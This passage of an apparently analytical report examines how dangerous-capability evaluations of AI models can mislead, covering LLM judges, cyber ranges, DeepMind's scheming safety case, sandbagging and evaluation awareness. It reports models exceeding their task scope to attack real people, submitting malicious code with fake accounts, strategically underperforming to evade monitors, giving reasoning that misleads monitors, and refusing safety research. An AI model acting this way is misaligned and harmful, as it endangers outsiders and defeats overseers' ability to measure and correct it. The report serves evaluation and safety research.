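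A more dangerous failure can occur when assessors measure the judge's errors on one model and use them to correct another's score. Lee and colleagues show that this correction works if the judge's error rate on true successes is the same for both models, and so is its error rate on true failures, even if one model succeeds far more often. Fiedler tested a case where this condition fails, with Qwen 2.5 as the model people had already labelled and Gemma 3 as the new model. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the correction moved Gemma 3's score from 69.9 per cent to 24.4, when its true accuracy was 76.6. If the threshold for concern were 50 per cent, assessors would have flagged Gemma 3 using the raw score but wrongly cleared it using the corrected one.

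Fiedler therefore recommends having people label outputs from every model and reporting how far the judge's accuracy differs between models. Assessors can then use a method called PPI++, which starts from the success rate among the human-labelled outputs and refines it with the judge's scores. If the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels. PPI++ put Gemma 3's biology accuracy at about 81 per cent, much closer to the truth. It also correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen, but estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8.

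### Reading what the judge rejected

A rule-out needs only an upper bound on the true rate, and assessors can get one without the full correction. They can leave every output that the judge accepted in the score, since wrongly accepted failures only raise it. The remaining danger is that the judge rejected real successes, so people should read a random sample of the rejected outputs. The bound is then

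true rate ≤ observed rate + (1 − observed rate) × share of rejected outputs that really succeeded.

Suppose the judge accepts 20 per cent of a model's outputs, and experts find no successes among 100 of the rejected ones. With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3 per cent of the rejected outputs were successes. Rejected outputs are 80 per cent of the total, so these successes would add at most 2.4 points, giving a true rate of no more than 22.4 per cent on this set of outputs. That is well below a threshold of 30 per cent. The model that scored 29.75 per cent would almost certainly have failed this check, because about 9 per cent of its rejected outputs were successes and experts who read 100 of them would have found some.

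The experts check the new model's own outputs, so the judge doesn't have to behave as it did on earlier models. However, the experts must be able to recognise a success. For one of the sets that Mu used, the requests were much simpler than designing a new weapon, yet the three people who labelled each response still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. On harder tasks, experts may reject an unfamiliar plan that would have worked, which would make the upper bound too low. They are most likely to make this mistake with a very capable model.

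## Arguing from an easier test to a harder real task

Even if a judge grades every output correctly, the score only describes what the model did in the test. Assessors also need the transfer premise to conclude anything about the world. They often defend it by arguing that the test was easier than reality, so a model that fails the test would surely fail the real task.

This inference holds only if every way the model could succeed at the real task corresponds to a way of passing the test that is no harder. A model that could do the real task could then also pass the test, so a model that cannot pass the test cannot do the real task.

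Simplifying a task can remove obstacles, routes to success, or both. Leaving out an obstacle, such as a guard, only makes the test easier, so the condition still holds. The condition fails if the test leaves out a route the model could have used to succeed, such as asking a colleague for help. Many tests leave out some of each, so a test with fewer obstacles than the real task can still be harder to pass.

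### One extra route

Suppose a real task has four steps. A model completes each of the first three half the time, and gets past the fourth, an obstacle that the test leaves out, 40 per cent of the time. The model therefore passes the test 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and would complete the real task 5 per cent of the time. If the developer's threshold is a 20 per cent chance of completing the real task, the test is conservative and the developer is right to conclude that the model falls below the threshold.

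The table shows what happens if the world also offers one thing that the test did not.

| What the world adds | Effect on the real task | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 5% |
| A human helper | Rescues half of all failed steps | 30% |
| More time | Allows five independent attempts | 23% |
| A better tool | Raises the first three steps to 80% each | 20.5% |
| An easier target | Lacks the obstacle and one other step | 25% |

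Any one of these additions takes the model past the threshold, even though the test score is still 12.5 per cent and the test leaves out a real obstacle. To catch this, assessors need to list what an attacker would have that the model in the test did not, as well as the obstacles they removed.

A very low score is less reassuring than it seems when a task has several steps. If the model completed each of the first three steps 10 per cent of the time, it would pass the test once in 1,000 attempts. The same helper would raise its success rate on the real task to about 12 per cent, because it improves every step and those improvements multiply.

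### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way even if it was misaligned. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out their two main claims:

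- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind needed to rule out only one of the two abilities, but the evidence about both comes from the same method, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A problem such as sandbagging could therefore undermine the evidence about both at once, leaving the argument without a backup.

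DeepMind's five stealth tests covered concealing an action, avoiding an automated monitor, breaking rules strategically over a long task, dealing with patterns of oversight, and influencing a person's decision. Another 11 tests measured situational awareness. In nine, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

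Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests of concealment, monitor avoidance and long-term rule-breaking, and did not reliably pass the awareness tests. The test of influence was less reassuring, since current models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

### How much the tests supported

Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the safety case. They praised it as unusually explicit, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether they would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if the claim were false.

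The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

The tests of concealment and monitor avoidance were the most informative, because a model as stealthy as the best humans should have done much better on them. Failure on the long rule-breaking task was less informative, since a stealthy model that planned badly would also fail. A test can be simpler than the real world and still require a skill that is unnecessary for some real-world routes. DeepMind had acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific.

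The reviewers counted the 11 awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine followed the same pattern. A model might fail those nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, regardless of what it knows about its situation. Most of the tests also ran in a single session and could not measure awareness that a model builds up over many sessions or gets from information the deployed system supplies.

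DeepMind also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues wrote in a table of objections that this comparison "inverts on 2/5 tasks", meaning the model did better than people on two of the five. The entry does not name the tasks or give scores. The two tasks are presumably the tests on oversight patterns and on influencing decisions, which the April review counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

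The reversals do not show that the model was as stealthy as the best humans. The reviewers thought that speed, persuasiveness or time pressure on users might explain the results. DeepMind also had very few human scores and warned readers to treat them with caution. This scarcity weakens the three comparisons that favoured DeepMind's claim as much as the two that did not.

How much the reversals matter depends on whether causing harm requires every skill that the tests measured. If it does, a model that lacks one skill is safe, even with strong results on two tests. But if different routes to harm need different skills, the model needs only the skills for one route. Poor results on three tests then do not offset good results on the other two, and an average over all five would hide the risk.

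### Severe harm without stealth

DeepMind argued by analogy that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In each case the damage came from a single change that ordinary controls had failed to stop, without anything like expert concealment.

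CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Both cases were accidents, whereas the safety case was about deliberate, covert action, so they do not show how much skill it would take to cause such damage on purpose. But DeepMind's argument included the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and one clear exception is enough to refute that.

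Here the route condition applies to the whole safety case instead of a single test. A claim that every route to harm needs two particular abilities depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for routes that don't need both. According to Barrett and colleagues, safety engineers commonly start by listing the ways harm could happen, then argue about each. DeepMind's case started from the two abilities instead. The April review recommended either narrowing the main claim to harm through scheming in a specified setting or adding arguments about the other routes.

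Barrett and colleagues also argue that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case, one that relies on safeguards around the model. They imagined a robotics company using Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots. The company would get the model but not DeepMind's oversight, so DeepMind's conclusion would not apply to the company. They intended to remove the inability argument from later versions of the company's safety case, and they expect that such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models.

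### Cyber ranges without defenders

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The range has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

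The missing defenders affect different conclusions in different ways.

| Result on the range | Conclusion | Effect of leaving out defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The model could not take over the same network with defenders | Strengthens it |
| Failure | The model could not break into real companies | Strengthens it only if the range includes every route that real companies offer |
| Success | The model can attack a similar undefended network | None |
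| Success | The model can attack a well-defended network | Weakens it |

AISI was also careful about what it inferred from failure. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range about operational technology (the equipment that runs industrial processes). AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. When a test's steps have a fixed order, you can't tell from an early failure whether the model could do the later ones, and a real attacker may have another way past the early step. The caution was justified, since The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had cleared both ranges.

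In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of GPT-6.2 Astra runs at 12. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this range, with 95 per cent confidence.

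Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Zero Energy is easier than a real network in some respects. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team to respond. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

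Other simplifications removed possible attack routes. The range had no real users, cloud services or legacy systems, all of which most companies have. No person guided the model, and AISI said that human guidance, better software around the model or a larger budget could all improve the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure therefore shows that, working alone with the same resources, it would almost certainly also fail against this network with a security team watching. The failure is much weaker evidence that Sol could not break into a real company. Sol was one of the OpenAI models that together broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, five months before AISI published these results. It may not have been able to do that alone, but in the real intrusion it could work with other models, which it could not do in Zero Energy.

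The two newer models' successes show that they can take over a fairly well-secured network that nobody is actively defending. How much a defender would reduce their success rate is uncertain. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, compared an AI attacker's results with and without AI defenders. The attacker's success ranged from 41 to 100 per cent across scenarios without defenders and from 0 to 55 per cent with them. On two of the networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the best defensive strategy cut the attacker's success from 100 per cent to zero.

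Defenders did not always make a difference. On a simulated company network, the strongest defending model slowed the attacker to a third of its previous speed and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45 per cent. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times as fast, but locked itself out and still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. The security company Alias Robotics led the study, and its AI defenders may differ from a human security team. Even so, the results show why assessors cannot apply a standard discount to scores from undefended ranges, since the right discount could be anything from nothing to the whole score.

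Evaluators also apply the word "hardened" to different targets, which adds to the difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI then reported that the same model had solved its Zero Energy range. The findings are compatible because Zero Energy lacked several real protections, but a reader of the earlier report might easily have expected the model to fail there.

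A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can develop attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Success on an undefended range does not by itself show that a model has reached this threshold, but it can remove the evidence that the model is below it, because ruling out the threshold would rely on the model failing the test. After preliminary tests of Astra before its release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level.

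Restoring missing routes to a test can be dangerous. AISI used to let agents go online during cyber tests, because real attackers can. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that AISI introduced afterwards. These controls are clearly justified, but if they remove tools that a real attacker would have, a model's failure will be weaker evidence than before that it can't carry out a real attack.

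### Benchmarks and messy real work

In its 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also argued from an easier test to harder real tasks. It treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real ability because agents had rarely done as well in messy settings. It based this partly on its study of experienced programmers, who had gained little or nothing from early-2025 AI tools.

The programmer study measured time saved, which depends on how long people spend checking the agent's work as well as on what the agent can do. METR estimated that, in some areas at least, reviewing and correcting code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A tenfold speed-up of AI research would therefore require nearly full automation. This is a good argument about research, where the results have to be right, but a weaker one for a general upper bound on ability, because someone who cares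 less about quality can skip the checking.

Whether the real world is harder than a benchmark also depends on how many successes a task requires. An agent that avoids serious mistakes on 95 per cent of days has only about a 21 per cent chance of running a shop for 30 days without one, so the real job is much harder than a one-day test. But an attacker who can try many targets may need to succeed only once, so a benchmark score of 5 per cent would understate what that attacker could achieve.

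One of METR's two dangers, speeding up research tenfold, requires agents to be reliable all the time. The other is an agent escaping human control. METR argued that such an agent would have to acquire and defend resources while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams tried to stop it, which also requires reliability. But if many copies tried, perhaps only one would need to succeed, so the benchmark is less clearly an upper bound for escape than for the research speedup.

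In cybersecurity, evidence from real systems now makes METR's premise hard to rely on. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a trial on a university network with 8,000 machines, in which ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents, outperformed nine of the ten human participants. AISI tried several frontier models on a copy of its own platform with the same detection systems and defences as the real one, and every model found something worth fixing. The Hugging Face intrusion is further evidence against relying on the premise.

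None of this evidence compares a model's benchmark score with its success rate on equivalent real work, so it cannot show whether the gap METR observed has closed. Finding a flaw in a platform is also easier than taking the platform over. But to dismiss a high cyber score, an assessor would have to assume that real networks are so much messier than tests that agents fail on them, and the evidence shows that agents can succeed there.

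For software and research work, METR's forecast of benchmark scores has held up, but its premise about how those scores relate to real work is less well tested. Its worst-case projection for OpenAI's models was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and in June METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure. That measurement supports the extrapolation but doesn't test the premise. METR based its comparison with real work on agents with time horizons of one or two hours, and agents with horizons several times longer may no longer fail in the same ways.

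An up-to-date test would give current agents both benchmark tasks and real jobs of similar length, and grade both to the same standard. On the real jobs, the agents would need their usual help, time and tools. If they succeeded more often on the real jobs in some area, such as finding software flaws, assessors could not use the benchmark as an upper bound in that area, even if agents still did badly in others, such as running shops.

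## Models that behave differently when tested

Poor prompts, lenient judges and missing defenders are faults in the test, but a model can also cause errors by behaving differently in a test than it does elsewhere. This threatens the independence premise, which is that an error does not start to understate capability as models become more capable.

If a test adds 5 points to every model's score, what assessors learned about the error from last year's model still holds for this year's. An error that inflates scores more as ability rises is also harmless when ruling out danger, since a dangerous model would score even further above its true level. The error becomes a problem if the test starts to score models too low near the threshold, where assessors have had few models to check it on.

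### When a lower score means a more capable model

Suppose models score their true level up to 50 points, but withhold two points for every point above 50. Above 50, the score is

true level − 2 × (true level − 50) = 100 − true level.

A model with a true level of 70 therefore scores 30. The table shows what a developer with a threshold of 60 would see.

| True level | Score | Apparent margin below the threshold | Has the model reached the threshold? |
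|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | No |
| 55 | 45 | 15 | No |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

No model scores above 50, so the test can never show that a model has the capability. A score of 40 could come from a model 20 points below the threshold or from one that has just reached it. Once a model's ability passes 50, a lower score means a more capable model, so the most dangerous model in the table appears to have the widest margin of safety. A wide margin protects against a hidden error of limited size, but not against one that grows faster than ability.

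Assessors who checked this test on models with true levels of 30, 40 and 50 would have found no error. Adding a known upward error does not help either. If contamination added 5 points, the model at 70 would score 35. Assessors who knew that contamination had raised the score would wrongly conclude that the true level was at most 35.

Milder withholding would do less damage. If models withheld half a point for every point above 50, a true level of 60 would give a score of 55, and 70 would give 60. The score would still rise with ability, so a developer that knew about the withholding could treat 55 as the threshold.

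### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, lowers a capability score, so it is never conservative when the score is used to rule out a capability. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. A model can be aware of a test without sandbagging. Awareness can make its behaviour better or worse, and both can happen in the same test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave better than it would in use, so the test understates its misbehaviour. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would towards real people, so the test overstates its misbehaviour.

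There is little public evidence of models sandbagging on their own initiative, though researchers have trained models to hide abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how Astra behaves unprompted. But they weaken any rule-out that relies on finding no sign of sandbagging, because sandbagging by Astra might have left no sign.

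Refusals can also limit what a test reveals. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. Open refusals, which don't count as sabotage, leave fewer attempts in which sabotage could appear.

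Evaluation awareness is much better documented. For its recent system cards, Anthropic had an investigator review each transcript from its behavioural audit, using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 32 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

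UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43 per cent, because a model can consider the possibility without it affecting the model's behaviour.

If awareness affects behaviour, a figure as high as 96 per cent leaves very little evidence about how the model acts when it suspects nothing. Suppose evaluators see no misbehaviour in 100 independent trials, but the model suspected a test in 96 of them. In the worst case, suspicion always prevents misbehaviour, so only the other four trials are informative. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of misbehaviour without suspicion is then about 53 per cent. If the model would have acted the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation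 invariance, all 100 trials count and the upper bound is about 3 per cent. The evaluators therefore need to know both how often the model suspects a test and how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

### The claim that models treat tests as games

When a model misbehaves in an artificial scenario, a developer can argue that it was only role-playing. A model that attacks people it identifies as fictional characters might never attack real people, so the rate of misbehaviour in the test would be an upper bound on the rate in use. This argument works only if the model identifies the scenario as fictional, misbehaves for that reason, and recognises a real situation as real.

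Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2026 about three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation.

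The same month, researchers were able to test the argument after an incident at AISI, which was running a hacking challenge with seven models on two cyber ranges. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour.

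UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, which took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

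The conditions made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary use. Safeguards were missing, and in some runs faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. No one had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also went outside the challenge in some runs where it had everything needed to solve it.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it believed they were characters in the exercise, the incident would fit the claim that models treat tests as games. It would also show why that claim offers limited comfort, because the model would have mistaken real people for characters.

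### Replaying the attack

In October 2026 AISI published a replay of the incident, introduced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. They went back to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, models periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while another model without internet access simulated the results of its actions.

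After about four edits, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time when the researchers asked it directly. But the edits did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 edits, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, where continuing included preparing a harmful action. If the runs were independent, the true rate was at least 89 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

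An instruction therefore had a large effect on Mythos 5, but the replay detected no effect from information about who would be harmed. This undermines the idea that the model attacked *because* it thought the maintainer was fictional.

Anthropic did a similar experiment on one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. At one point in the transcript, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model's output described it as real or possibly real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which the model acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. But adding a line that explicitly described the host as live on the public internet stopped every attempt to upload the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs the model looked for a simulated way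 to upload it instead.

Anthropic's one plain statement may have worked where AISI's 16 edits failed partly because of its position. Anthropic put the statement in the latest output the model saw, whereas AISI's information was in a summary that the model read before up to 50 more turns. Anthropic also found that a reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

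AISI's replay began after the model had acted against the maintainer, so it is better evidence of whether the model would stop than of whether it would start. Anthropic added its evidence earlier, before the model had committed to uploading the package. Both experiments were simulations, and Mythos 5 might have been less willing to continue if it had been convinced the consequences were real. Järviniemi and colleagues think this is unlikely to change their main findings, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay's main results because it recognised the simulation too often.

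The experiments also cast doubt on whether Mythos 5 would recognise a real situation. When AISI asked it whether the maintainer was real, about 90 per cent of its answers cited a file in the project containing instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In Anthropic's incident, separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so in the middle of the task, when it clearly identified only about 1 per cent as coming from real systems.

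### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

The Mythos 5 result does not show that other models also disregard whether they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, two to five times each. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the explanation it usually gave in its written reasoning.

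| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
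| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, which a more capable model may get past, so its result is a poor guide to its successors. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both had higher rates. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs reached the model's context limit before the evaluation was due to end.

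The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. In the replay, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think its suspicions may partly explain this, since models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. AISI says it cannot tell whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about this.

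Anthropic's simulation of its PyPI incident offers some support for the claim about games. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have held back in a real situation. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation during the real incident, so such a statement could just as easily be an excuse for continuing as the reason for it.

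Two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave contradictory results. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra behaved worse than Sol, which the institute highlighted in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

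In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, Astra's written reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for Sol. AISI's figure of 32 per cent is too high if Astra attacked because it thought nothing was real, and OpenAI's 0 per cent is too low if Astra behaved well because it recognised the test. The scenarios also differed, and that alone may explain the gap between the two figures. Until someone varies Astra's awareness of being tested while keeping the scenario the same, neither figure is a safe upper bound on how often it would attack in use.

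### Consistency with earlier models

A break in the trend across successive models can reveal that a model has begun to hide something, but hiding does not always produce a visible break. In the worked example, five successive models with true levels of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 would score 30, 40, 50, 40 and 30, and anyone following the series would notice the fall. But if the last two models withheld just enough to score 50, the series would be 30, 40, 50, 50 and 50, which looks like an ordinary slowdown.

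Comparing several benchmarks makes this check stronger. METR did so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To hide a large jump in ability from that comparison, the model would have had to hold back on ordinary programming tests as well as on tests of dangerous abilities. Consistent scores are therefore good evidence against a large jump that a model hides on only one kind of test. They are weaker evidence if the model holds back on every test, or if the models that set the trend were already holding back.

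Trends in behaviour are less dependable than trends in capability. In AISI's simulations, the rate rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for Mythos 5, then fell to 1 per cent for Opus 5. An assessor who had extrapolated from Opus 4.8 would have badly underestimated the rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from experience with earlier models that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also lists among its limitations that capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

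### The model's written reasoning

Evaluators can also read what a model writes while it works. If a model writes that it will deliberately fail a test, that is strong evidence of sandbagging, and AISI needed such reasoning to understand its incident. But a model may still be sandbagging if it writes no such statement. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified it as at least partly a test of alignment. The question may have prompted the idea, although the exercise did contain clues to its purpose.

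A model's reasoning can also be an inaccurate account of why the model acts. After investigating its incidents further, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on their statements. Mythos 5's answers also depended on their supposed audience. It acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked an ordinary question, but 27 per cent of the time when told that the answer would stay private.

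Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that its new monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the internet as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened did catch the upload. It is therefore important for an assessor to check a model's explanations against its actions.

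### Assurances about training

A developer may argue that nothing in a model's training would have taught it to deceive evaluators, but outsiders can rarely check this. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they lacked the information to test this.

Anthropic had that information and still found no single cause. It did find examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced such reasoning on a test that Anthropic kept out of training. This is evidence that the newer models' improvement is at least partly genuine, but it covers only one kind of fault and does not show how much of the improvement came from training.

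Assurances about training can rule out particular causes, such as training on the test, but a developer that knows exactly how it trained a model may still be wrong about how the model will behave. In its August report, Anthropic judged it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training had produced pervasive hidden misalignment. It called such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two other arguments, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment. The alignment assessment is also the evidence that evaluation awareness most directly threatens, and Anthropic lists as another limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

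Independent access would make these assurances easier to check. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

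## How assessors choose errors to report and respond to alarms

Assessors can introduce errors of their own. If they look harder for flaws that raised a score than for flaws that lowered it, the test will look conservative even when it isn't, which breaks the completeness premise. They break the use premise if they accept every reassuring result and find a reason to discount every alarming one, because then no result could have led them to act.

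Neither habit requires dishonesty. People check an alarming result for mistakes because it may delay a release, and they have much less reason to recheck a reassuring one.

### Checking only one kind of result

Suppose a model passes 58 of 100 tasks, and the threshold is 55. Six of the passes are undeserved because the model exploited a bug, and six of the failures are undeserved because the tasks were faulty. These errors cancel, so the true score is also 58. The table shows what assessors would report if they caught every mistake in the runs they checked.

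| Runs checked | Corrected score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only | 52 | Below the threshold |
| Failures only | 64 | Over the threshold |
| Both | 58 | Over the threshold |

If assessors check only the passes, they find six real mistakes and correct them properly, but they clear a model that is over the threshold. They might even argue that 52 is too high, because they have probably missed some other undeserved passes.

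Checking only the failures raises the score instead. If the true level were 50 and the flaws were the same, assessors would report 56 and raise a false alarm. That bias is conservative for a rule-out but not for a rule-in. METR looked for ways it might have underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found the seven faulty tasks. Such a search could produce this bias, because looking for faults that make a capable model fail will mostly find reasons to raise the score.

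METR also looked for errors in the other direction by checking for cheating. But its main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes counted cheating as failure and included the faulty tasks. Both choices lowered the estimate, making it the lowest of the four possible combinations. This did no harm, because METR published the other three estimates and its conclusion held even with the highest. A reader who had seen only the main estimate could not have known whether the conclusion depended on these choices.

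### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

The same problem can arise when assessors ask people for their opinions. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". The concern was that AI models could speed up technical progress, particularly in AI itself, enough to upset the balance of power between nations or help a model with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's most capable model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6.

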